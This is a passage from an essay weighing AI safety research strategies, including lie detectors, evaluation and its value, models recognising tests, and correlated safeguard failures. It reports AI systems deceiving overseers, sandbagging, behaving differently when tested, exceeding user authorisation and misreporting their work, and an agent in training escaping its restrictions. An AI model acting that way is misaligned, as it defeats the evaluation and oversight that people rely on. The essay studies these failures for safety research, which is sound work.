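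Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues reported the most discouraging result for a general lie detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026). They collected about 200,000 answers from eight families of models in 12 settings. As in MASK, they looked for answers given under pressure that contradicted neutral ones. They then had GPT-5 review the candidates with full information, which changed about a quarter of the labels.

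Training versions of Google's Gemma 3 on half of the kinds of lie raised detection from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds, but detection reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others, barely better than just asking. A detector trained on models that denied being able to make pictures out of text also spotted models that deliberately played bad chess, perhaps because both involve claiming to be unable. Detectors trained on factual lies did badly on role-play.

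Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned to recognise each setting instead of deception. They also consider that some of the examples they labelled as lies may not have been lies. For example, when a question has a star beside one of the possible answers, a model may choose that answer and then justify it without mentioning the star. If the computation that writes the explanation has no access to the reason for the choice, the model isn't concealing anything, and no amount of training could teach it to report the real cause.

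Large models did better in the same study, with Qwen3-235B scoring 0.98–0.99 when the researchers simply asked it whether a lie had occurred. But this shows only that it can recognise lies like these, most of which a careful reader with access to the facts could also catch.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can reveal what a dishonest answer hides. In the letter example, the model had written in its reasoning that exact word counts were hard and that it should approximate. The private reasoning of Anthropic's reward-hacking model also contradicted what the model told the user about its goals.

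The reasoning may leave out what drove the answer, though, as in the star example. Some companies also hide or edit it, so outsiders can't use it on every model. When Wang's group showed the detector the reasoning as well as the answer, its score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 in the cipher setting and by about 0.01–0.02 in two others. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that written reasoning had become less informative for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

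This also affects the study of honesty, because Cooney's group relied on written reasoning to establish what its test models believed. If newer models reveal less in their written reasoning, researchers will find it harder to build trustworthy tests for them. Confessions may be less affected, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without writing any reasoning first.

### Honesty against each threat

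Honesty would help most against a model that games its reward, because the model often has information its developers lack. If it faked a word count or planted a false bug, an honest model can report that, and the developers can correct the reward. They would still miss cheating that the model didn't recognise as cheating.

The effect on scheming is unclear. A model that answered every question honestly couldn't scheme for long, since developers could ask about its goals, but most of the evidence comes from models that don't lie consistently. The models in Wang's study, including those trained to lie, often flagged their own falsehoods when researchers quoted the statements in a new conversation. Wang and colleagues take this as some evidence that consistent deception may not arise easily, but they didn't try hard to build a model that would maintain its lies. Confession training would also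 leave a schemer with a reason to lie. Admitting a hidden goal wouldn't lower its reward on the task, but developers who read the admission might retrain it.

Honesty does little against a user with bad intentions, because he usually wants true information. It could even help him, since an honest answer to someone asking how to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi would be a correct one. A company would prefer that the model refuse, which Evans's definitions permit, but then the refusal, rather than honesty, protects the neighbour. Honesty training might do more against scams and propaganda, where the user wants the model to write falsehoods.

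Honesty work also does little against a system that sincerely pursues something harmful. Wang's group hopes to catch behaviour that the model itself understands to be flawed or unsafe, but a system may see no flaw in what it is doing. In the economic drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each company's AI could honestly report that it was replacing workers because its owner had asked it to. Truthful systems might still help a little there, since Evans expects them to improve public knowledge and make it easier for organisations that distrust each other to cooperate. To help against a sharp left turn, honesty would have to survive the jump in abilities, and Soares doubts that work on truthful AI deals with that problem.

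In the invented payoff table, honesty research might therefore score 0 against misuse, 5 against gaming and 0 against a sharp left turn. Better supervision, with 1, 7 and 0, would dominate it. The case for separate honesty research then depends on scheming, which the table leaves out. If honesty research removed at least one more point of risk from scheming than supervision did, supervision would no longer dominate it. The two also overlap, because honest reports could improve supervision, so a funder couldn't simply add the 5 to the 7.

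## The science of evaluation and the value of knowing the danger

Honesty training, interpretability and better supervision reduce risk only if the techniques work. Evaluation can reduce risk even if none of them works, because people can sometimes detect a danger they don't know how to fix, and a company that learns its model is dangerous can keep it off the market. This makes evaluation the most natural candidate for a problem worth working on across threat models. A researcher who fears plagues and one who fears hidden goals need different tests, but both want somebody to know about the danger in time.

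A test reduces risk only by changing someone's choice. Decision theorists measure its worth by the **value of information**, which is the average loss from choosing without the information minus the average loss from choosing with it.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm, and holding back a safe one does 40, because people lose its benefits. The other two outcomes do no harm. Without a test, releasing the model does 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm on average and holding it back does 0.8 × 40 = 32, so the company releases it.

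Now the company gets a test that catches 70% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the company holds back every model that sets off the alarm, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 from dangerous models the test misses and 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2 from false alarms. The total is 9.2, so the test is worth 10.8.

If models learn to recognise the test and it catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, an alarm is as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one. Obeying the alarm would bring an expected loss of 21.2, compared with 20 for ignoring it. A company that understands this will ignore the alarm, so the test is worth nothing. Even an accurate test is worth nothing if the company would release the model whatever the result.

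A test that catches a share d of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones saves 20d − 32f here, or nothing if that is negative. If it wrongly flags 10% of safe models, it has to catch more than 16% of dangerous ones to save anything.

The value also depends on how worried the company was initially. The last column below shows the average cost when the test catches only 10% but the company still believes it catches 70%.

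| Chance that the model is dangerous | Cost with no test | Cost with a working test | Cost with a broken test that the company trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 9.2 | 21.2 |
| 40% | 24 | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The test helps only a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous. If the company initially puts the chance of danger at 2%, most alarms are false, and it releases the model even when the test raises one. At 80%, even a model that passes is more likely than not to be dangerous, so the company holds it back. The broken test does the most harm at 40%, because the company would have held the model back if it had never run the test.

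The best argument that evaluation is useful across threat models is that this calculation doesn't depend on why the model is dangerous. It does assume that dangerous and safe models get different results, that the test measures the danger that matters, and that someone will hold a model back because of the result.

### Models that recognise tests

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model can get a perfect score partly because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. It collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model questions about where a transcript came from. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models could pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than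 its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. What models say without being asked gives a lower limit. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Sonnet 4.5, which show that the rate at which it said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

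A rise of that size could destroy the value of a test. Suppose dangerous models behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. A test that would otherwise catch 70% of them catches 56% if they recognise it a fifth of the time, and is still worth 8 in the example. If they recognise it four-fifths of the time, it catches 14% and is worth nothing.

Real models that recognise a test do not always behave better in it. They may behave the same way regardless, or behave worse because they treat a simulation as having no consequences. Test recognition can therefore produce false alarms as well as missed dangers. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test of skill, so someone who worries only about misuse has a reason to care about test recognition too.

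An evaluator who can't trust a result can refuse to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. This is the right response to an unreliable test, but the developer knows no more about the model's alignment than before.

One OpenAI method, meant to make tests more realistic, removes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the rest of the conversation still carried the style of whichever model wrote it, even when they replaced up to nine messages. Every model they tried rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

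Even measuring whether a model recognises a test is difficult, because the result can depend on the question asked. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of coding and professional work as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but more than 89% when they asked about the transcripts' origin. They warn that such choices can affect the results more than differences between models do, so a company could pick the question that makes its tests look realistic.

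### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can stop being informative even if no model hides anything. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* explains that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR thought the tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known models of the time, but could not precisely measure how capable a model in that range was.

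The results near the top also depend more on statistical assumptions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models with fewer assumptions. He found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour, but that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. A company that planned its safeguards by extending the line on the chart could misjudge when it will need them.

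METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Wen and colleagues had expected evaluation design to become the main bottleneck once agents took over well-specified research. If agents can't yet design useful evaluations, newcomers have a reason to learn how.

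People also disagree about what the existing numbers mean for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over the messier ones found in real jobs. He cites OpenAI's data on its own internal use. In that data, the length of task that models finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

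METR's study of Anthropic seems to point the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave the polls very little weight. It also warned that its main index may overstate the gain because it uses tasks that are easy to check, which is close to Naam's complaint. Both findings may be true, but they would lead a company to different decisions about how soon to prepare for AI that builds its own successors.

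### Benchmarks and laboratory work

A precise test result is of little use if it measures something other than the danger. Leading models do better than human experts on written biology tests, but someone worried about bioweapons wants to know whether a model would help a novice make a virus, which also takes manual skill and practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers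 off. The researchers who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though a difference of that size could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. AI gave many people step-by-step instructions for growing cells but wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA.

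The result doesn't show that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues designed the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Few participants in either group succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests that the models help more than the completion rates show.

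The trial is still informative because experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without. A company that relied on benchmarks or those predictions would have overestimated how much mid-2025 models helped novices with lab work. But OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the trial was running, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them have improved. They also provided the equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. A test this realistic takes months, and the benchmarks that developers can finish before a release leave out the hands-on work.

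Other threat models are harder to address with evaluations. No test of a single model would reveal the economic drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and holding one model back wouldn't stop it.

### Whether anyone acts

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

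This is good evidence that alignment tests can change a decision, but OpenAI probably gave up less by acting on these results than it would have by acting on some others. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company interested only in sales might have delayed it too. It would be harder to delay a model that customers loved but that failed a test for hidden goals.

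The training pauses of 2026 followed incidents rather than test results. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

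The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The pause lasted less than two weeks and ended with better containment. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

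The worked example assumes that holding back a dangerous model removes all of the expected harm. This assumption is weak because the company may keep running the model internally, as it did with the unreleased research model behind the September agent. If holding back removes only half of the expected harm, the 70% test is worth 3.8 instead of 10.8.

Competition has the same effect. If rivals would release an equally dangerous model anyway, a company prevents less harm by holding its own back. Once more than about 77% of the harm would happen regardless, the company loses more than it gains by obeying the alarm, and the test is worth nothing to it. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if they could meet safety standards. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing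 development*, it dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That may be a reasonable response to rivals who won't stop, but it makes any test Anthropic runs less valuable. An agreement binding all the companies would make the same test more valuable without any new research.

A company can also respond by limiting a model instead of withholding it. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity, which Mint describes as meaning that a model can, with the right tools, find unknown weaknesses in secure systems and develop attacks on them without human help. OpenAI released the model but, as Axios reported, restricted access to its most powerful cyber tools. Cheaper responses make a company more likely to act, but they don't always make a test more valuable. Suppose a restriction removed all the danger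 and cost only 10 on a safe model. The company could restrict every model at an average cost of 8, and using the 70% test would lower that only to 6.8, so evaluation is worth most when effective precautions are expensive.

The people who could act on the evidence may also not see it. Anthropic invited METR in, but it had the right to remove confidential information from the published report and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. That is a fair concern, and publishing some measurements could do harm. But without those details, regulators and rival companies have to take METR's word for the conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the report. In a post quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the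 "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### Finding out how hard alignment is

Some people think the most valuable thing to measure is the difficulty of alignment itself. *How difficult is AI alignment* finds no consensus on this in the field and proposes a scale of difficulty. If alignment is very hard, most work on current techniques achieves little, and the best response is for companies and governments to stop AI development together. If it is fairly easy, stopping would forgo many benefits, and researchers should put more effort into preventing misuse. Finding out how hard alignment is might also be much easier than solving it. In 2023, Anthropic called this one of its top priorities, partly so that it could raise the alarm if alignment turned out to be very hard.

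The invented payoff table illustrates how much it could be worth to know which threat is real. A funder who gave misuse, gaming the measure and a sharp left turn probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 expected to remove 3.8 points of risk by putting all her money into better supervision. If she could learn beforehand which threat was real, she would fund the best specialised problem for that threat and expect to remove 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.3 points. If payoffs are proportional to money, she could spend up to about 40% of her budget on finding out and still come out ahead.

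She would learn less from a realistic study. In Soares's story nothing looks wrong before the sharp left turn, so suppose her study lets her recognise misuse but not distinguish a coming left turn from ordinary gaming. She then funds supervision in both of the latter cases, even when only theory would help, and expects 5.3 points, which justifies spending at most about 28% of the budget on the study.

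The main dispute is whether anyone can measure the difficulty of alignment early. Optimists reason that if training tends to produce deceptive goals, or goals that break in new situations, researchers should be able to produce small versions of these failures in weaker systems. Experiments such as those on insecure code and reward hacking partly support this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that people can still read and understand what current models do, so nobody has yet had to supervise a system whose work is too difficult to check. On that view, today's successes are little evidence of how hard that supervision will be.

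Failures can therefore be stronger evidence about the difficulty of alignment than good behaviour is. Suppose a researcher thinks that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that current models would look well behaved 90% of the time if it is hard and always if it is easy. Good behaviour lowers her probability that it is hard only from 50% to about 47%, whereas a failure that could occur only if alignment is hard would prove that it is. Solving the easier problems first to see how fast the work goes has the same weakness, because it assumes that the difficulty rises smoothly.

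This research is the best only if people would also respond to a bad answer. Companies have so far stopped for days or weeks, after incidents that anyone could understand. If alignment is very hard, all developers would need to hold back together for years. If it is moderately hard, someone still has to develop the techniques, and knowing the difficulty only helps them choose which ones.

A researcher who wants to persuade governments to stop AI development has a reason to build the most alarming demonstration she can. But if she could have built one whether alignment was hard or easy, it is as uninformative as a test that flags safe and dangerous models equally often, and a careful official would be right to ignore it.

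## Whether broad research fails in the hardest scenarios

Broad research does worst against a sharp left turn, in which a model's abilities jump. Partial interpretability tools probably wouldn't help, honesty training would have to survive the jump, and behavioural tests run beforehand would show no problem. Critics of broad research think these weaknesses have the same cause.

Critics argue that methods work broadly because current models resemble one another. A probe, for example, can be useful on Claude, Gemini and Llama, and against both misuse and gaming. These models represent many concepts as directions in their activations, they learned most of those concepts from human text, and they usually behave in a new conversation much as they did in similar ones during training. The critics add that the hardest scenarios are hard because these regularities break down. If both claims are right,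 broad methods will fail where people need them most, and several will fail at once.

| Method | What it relies on | How it could fail after a sharp left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and steering | The model represents a concept as it did when researchers fitted the probe | The system thinks in new concepts |
| Honesty training | Answers people can check predict answers they can't | New abilities give the system new reasons to mislead |
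| Experiments on training | Behaviour comes from training | The system learns mostly from its own notes, tools and reasoning |
| Behavioural tests | The system acts in use as it does in tests | It has options in use that no test could offer |

The objection concerns systems that become far more capable than anything their developers have tested, so it doesn't cover every hard scenario. The economic drift Kulveit and colleagues describe, for example, is hard to stop even if every regularity in the table holds, and broad methods do poorly there because the problem lies outside the models.

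### What Soares and Yudkowsky predict

Soares argues that skills would carry over even when good behaviour didn't, because almost any task teaches a system to reason accurately. Training on many tasks therefore pushes different systems towards the same general skills. Nothing similar pushes their goals towards what developers want, since a system can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal. A system that reasons well will also see that it can't achieve its goal if somebody shuts it down, so its skills start to work against its training to accept shutdown.

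Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) asks which research plans deal with the sharp left turn. Most of the post consists of conversations with imagined versions of other researchers, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of them. An imaginary Cotton-Barratt suggests that developers could ask a truthful system whether it was plotting to deceive them. Soares replies that this helps only if truthfulness is more likely than other good traits to survive the turn, and he has seen no reason to think so. He compares making a system truthful to building one that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody knows how to keep a very capable system pointed even at that goal, and "diamond" is much easier to define than "truth". Anyone who managed it would know how to point a system at a goal of their choosing, and truthfulness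 would be one of the goals they could choose.

He has two worries about eliciting latent knowledge, the plan to train a reporter that passes on what a model knows. First, a system might gain most of its new abilities outside training, as people gained modern technology through culture rather than genes, and developers would then have no easy way to train out the bad behaviour. Second, the system might develop concepts that the reporter can't interpret. He compares this to someone who learns to read the visual cortex by scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, and then has to interpret a human thinking about topology. If the reporter became capable enough to keep up, developers would have to work out how to keep it honest.

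Soares is more favourable to interpretability, but thinks it would solve the central problem only under three conditions, all of which he doubts. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts after the turn, the system's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim the system at a chosen concept, and the tools would have to give people a deep enough understanding to do so. He still wants more effort spent on interpretability, because he expects it to make some other plan that does address the problem more effective.

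Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, MIRI, makes the case for joint failure most directly in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). He argues that developers have to train alignment into a system while it is too weak to kill anyone, then depend on that training when it is strong enough to kill everyone, with no second attempt. He expects many of the assumptions behind alignment to fail at about the same time, when a system's abilities grow quickly. Like Soares, he cites human evolution as a precedent, and he stresses that contraception arrived late, in a burst of technology unlike anything in the environment where humans evolved.

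Yudkowsky also guesses how many problems will show up in advance. One alignment problem is that very capable systems may behave well to deceive their developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of the others will first appear after it. This estimate is based on a single case, so a quarter or three-quarters would be nearly as reasonable.

Researchers can try to produce the later problems early, as they do with model organisms. Yudkowsky thinks this works only if they foresee all the dangerous problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still hold in the real case. If there were ten such problems, and researchers had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, they would get all ten right about 35% of the time. If half of the failures came from one common cause, that figure would rise to about 55%, because the failures would more often occur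 together. Common causes make safeguards that are meant to back one another up less reliable, for the same reason.

### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually plan to rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards at once in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail. It points out that extra layers help only to the extent that the techniques fail in different circumstances, and would add nothing if they all failed in the same ones.

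Suppose a company uses a probe, honesty training and behavioural tests, and each fails to stop a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a single common cause, such as a sharp left turn, which happens 10% of the time and defeats all three. In the remaining 90% of cases each safeguard fails one time in nine, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. The chance that all three fail is then

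0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower this only to about 10.0%. Replacing the behavioural tests with a safeguard that fails half the time, for reasons unrelated to the others' failures, would lower it to about 5.6%. A poor safeguard can therefore help more than a good one that shares the others' weakness, which is a reason to fund some specialised work even if it looks unimpressive on its own.

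The company could also badly underestimate its risk. If it tested the safeguards only on current models, it would never encounter the common cause. It would see each safeguard fail one time in nine and calculate that all three would fail together about 0.14% of the time, when the true rate would be more than 70 times higher.

Nanda's case for interpretability as one safeguard among several depends on it making different mistakes from behavioural tests. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this for current models, since steering exposed misbehaviour that the tests had missed. But the audit can't show that the two methods would still make different mistakes on a much more capable system.

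### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Some of the regularities that broad methods rely on have weakened without a sharp left turn. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and lie detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Written reasoning, which Nanda has called both very convenient and very fragile, has become less informative in GPT-6 Astra. But these regularities failed one at a time, and researchers noticed. This pattern is closer to what Google DeepMind assumes in its plan than to several regularities failing at once.

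Other evidence suggests that alignment has been easier than some people feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple (davidad) finds current models more aligned than he anticipated, although the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%. The article also says that the hardest problem is untouched, and quotes the view that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that even aligning a superintelligence may not be extremely hard, mainly because of the properties of language models. But it gives a rough guess that the work is only 10–20% done, and says the field probably won't finish in time at its present rate.

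The insecure-code experiments are also modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view that general ability has a simple core for training to find but alignment does not. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made some models behave worse in general, which suggests that something like overall character can spread from one setting to others in current models. The evidence is modest because the experiments mostly spread bad character, which Evans thinks is easier to spread than the kind developers want, and because they used models far weaker than the ones Yudkowsky has in mind.

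Soares said in 2022 that he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, or if people came to understand intelligence better. He didn't say which thresholds, except that full superintelligence would convince him but come too late to matter, so it is hard to say how much the gains in ability since then should count against his view.

Soares and Yudkowsky have since restated their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Soares drew on computer security to argue that alignment is nearly impossible at present. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers too little evidence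 for such a strong claim. They aren't neutral, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world. But their objection is fair to the extent that the theory predicts little that people could observe before the turn.

### How much the hardest case should count

Someone can accept the whole objection and still fund broad research, because the sharp left turn may not happen. In the invented payoff table, model understanding scored 1 against a sharp left turn, and if the objection is right, it should score 0. The funder earlier gave a sharp left turn a 20% probability, so this change lowers the expected value of model understanding only from 2.3 to 2.1. If returns are logarithmic, its share of the field's effort falls from about 24% to 23%.

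The change matters much more to someone who chose model understanding as a hedge. Model understanding would no longer help under every threat model, so it would no longer be robustly valuable in the plainest sense. Every row would contain a zero, so maximin would no longer favour it. Its largest regret would rise from 4 to 5, the same as for better supervision. The objection therefore most weakens the arguments for broad work that don't rely on probabilities.

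Research may also matter most where alignment is moderately difficult. If alignment is very easy, ordinary engineering will probably be enough, and if it is nearly impossible, a somewhat better monitor won't prevent catastrophe. Suppose a set of modest improvements doubles the odds of avoiding catastrophe. A 50% chance would rise to about 67%, but a 1% chance would rise only to about 2%, and a 99% chance only to about 99.5%.

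Two people can therefore agree about the overall risk and disagree about the value of modest work. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, whatever the details, should expect the same improvements to add about 12 points. Someone else might also estimate about 70%, but because she thinks there is a 70% chance of a world where success is 99% likely and a 30% chance of one where it is 1% likely. She should expect the improvements to add only about 0.6 of a point, since they change little in either world.

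### Ngo, Shah and Nanda on "marginalist" research

Rohin Shah raised this consideration with Richard Ngo in the discussion after Google DeepMind changed direction on interpretability. Ngo had complained of a "marginalist" mindset among researchers of his generation, and Shah had defended small improvements.

Ngo accepted that the word had conflated two kinds of work he doubts. One is research that no longer tries to make models more aligned and mainly aims to influence politics, and the other is engineering that tries to align them without seeking a deeper understanding. He wants more science, meaning work that could teach people something fundamental about intelligence and whose success they would know about beforehand. He fears a project to stop models behaving differently in tests could begin as engineering and drift into producing evidence for politicians and company leaders.

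Shah replied that work such as monitoring written reasoning, AI control and better supervision could each prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. He conceded that people might not know in advance that it would.

Ngo said that agent foundations and the reverse engineering of networks were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed "robustly good" to him. He couldn't tell whether evaluations, training on human ratings or almost all governance work did good or harm on balance. He meant that he was confident the effect of the first two is positive, not that they help under many threat models. Evaluation therefore fails his test despite being a strong candidate on breadth, and agent foundations passes despite having a breadth of one in the invented table.

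Shah doesn't think any research can be that safe. He would put at least a 10% chance on any community within the field making things worse, though he thinks scientific work is less likely to do so. He notes that a donation to a malaria charity could backfire too. He wants the work to reduce risk substantially on average. Ngo thinks that work without deeper principles depends on luck, and that trying to get lucky can do harm.

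Shah had assumed that Ngo thought catastrophe more likely than not, and was surprised to learn otherwise. He argued that if the outcome is in real doubt, many modest things should be able to improve it. He allowed for exceptions, such as believing that the world is either almost certainly safe or almost certainly doomed, but thought few people believed this. Ngo agreed that his own combination of views was rare. Nanda, who sided with Shah, doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment.

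### Warnings and the problems leaders can see

Even a pessimist might value broad research for the evidence of danger it produces. But in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that discovering a plot inside a medium-strength system doesn't teach anyone how to build a stronger one without a plot. If one company then refused to run its system, he expected another to destroy the world a couple of years later. In 2022, Soares also doubted that such evidence would help. He thought the chance for an agreement between AI companies had passed by about 2015, and that officials couldn't tell real solutions from bad ones.

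Their strategy has since moved towards persuasion. Soares used the podcast to argue for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky told Semafor, in Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025), that somebody had to say what was happening and see how the world responded. A ban needs the support of governments that aren't yet convinced. Good evidence of danger should therefore be worth more to Soares and Yudkowsky now than it was under their 2022 assumptions, even if it doesn't show anyone how to align an AI.

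Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objects to much broad work for a reason that doesn't depend on a sharp left turn. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and officials can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow a system's release until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure enough that they may allow the release anyway. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

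Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved a legible problem, and that there is a 10% chance each year that somebody solves an illegible one. If the legible problem takes five years, the chance that the illegible one is solved first is about 41%. If extra researchers shorten that to four years, the chance falls to about 34%.

Dai's examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build biological weapons or say they want humans extinct. He left illegible examples out of the post because he expected readers to dismiss them, but *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists some, including doubts about whether AI systems can reason well about philosophy and the way AI could concentrate resources and power. By his account, most broad research would count as work on fairly legible problems, since it addresses faults that people can already observe in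 current models.

The argument depends on leaders stopping for problems they understand. One reply to Dai's post points out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after an embarrassing incident in which the company's chatbot, Grok, became known as "MechaHitler". If the company in the example would release its system after four years regardless, the extra researchers would not reduce the time available to work on the illegible problem, and the system would at least be free of the legible fault.

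OpenAI's pause in September 2026 fits Dai's account better. Fixing a containment fault that everyone understood ended the delay within two weeks, but nothing suggests that anyone solved a less visible problem in the meantime. One case can't show how often this happens, and better containment may have been worth more than a longer pause.

Some legible research may also be a step towards solving harder problems, a defence Dai attributes to Christiano. People may need to learn how to align current models before they can supervise work that is beyond human judgement. Dai questions how strong this dependence is, and asks whether even less legible problems would be better to work on. Another commenter thinks progress on legible problems often directly makes the illegible ones worse, and gives training on human ratings as the main example.

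Dai's argument also challenges Ngo, who wants researchers to follow open-ended curiosity. Dai replied that this kind of curiosity drove much of the progress in AI that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when it began scaling up neural networks to do better on measurable tasks.

### Whether specialised work does better

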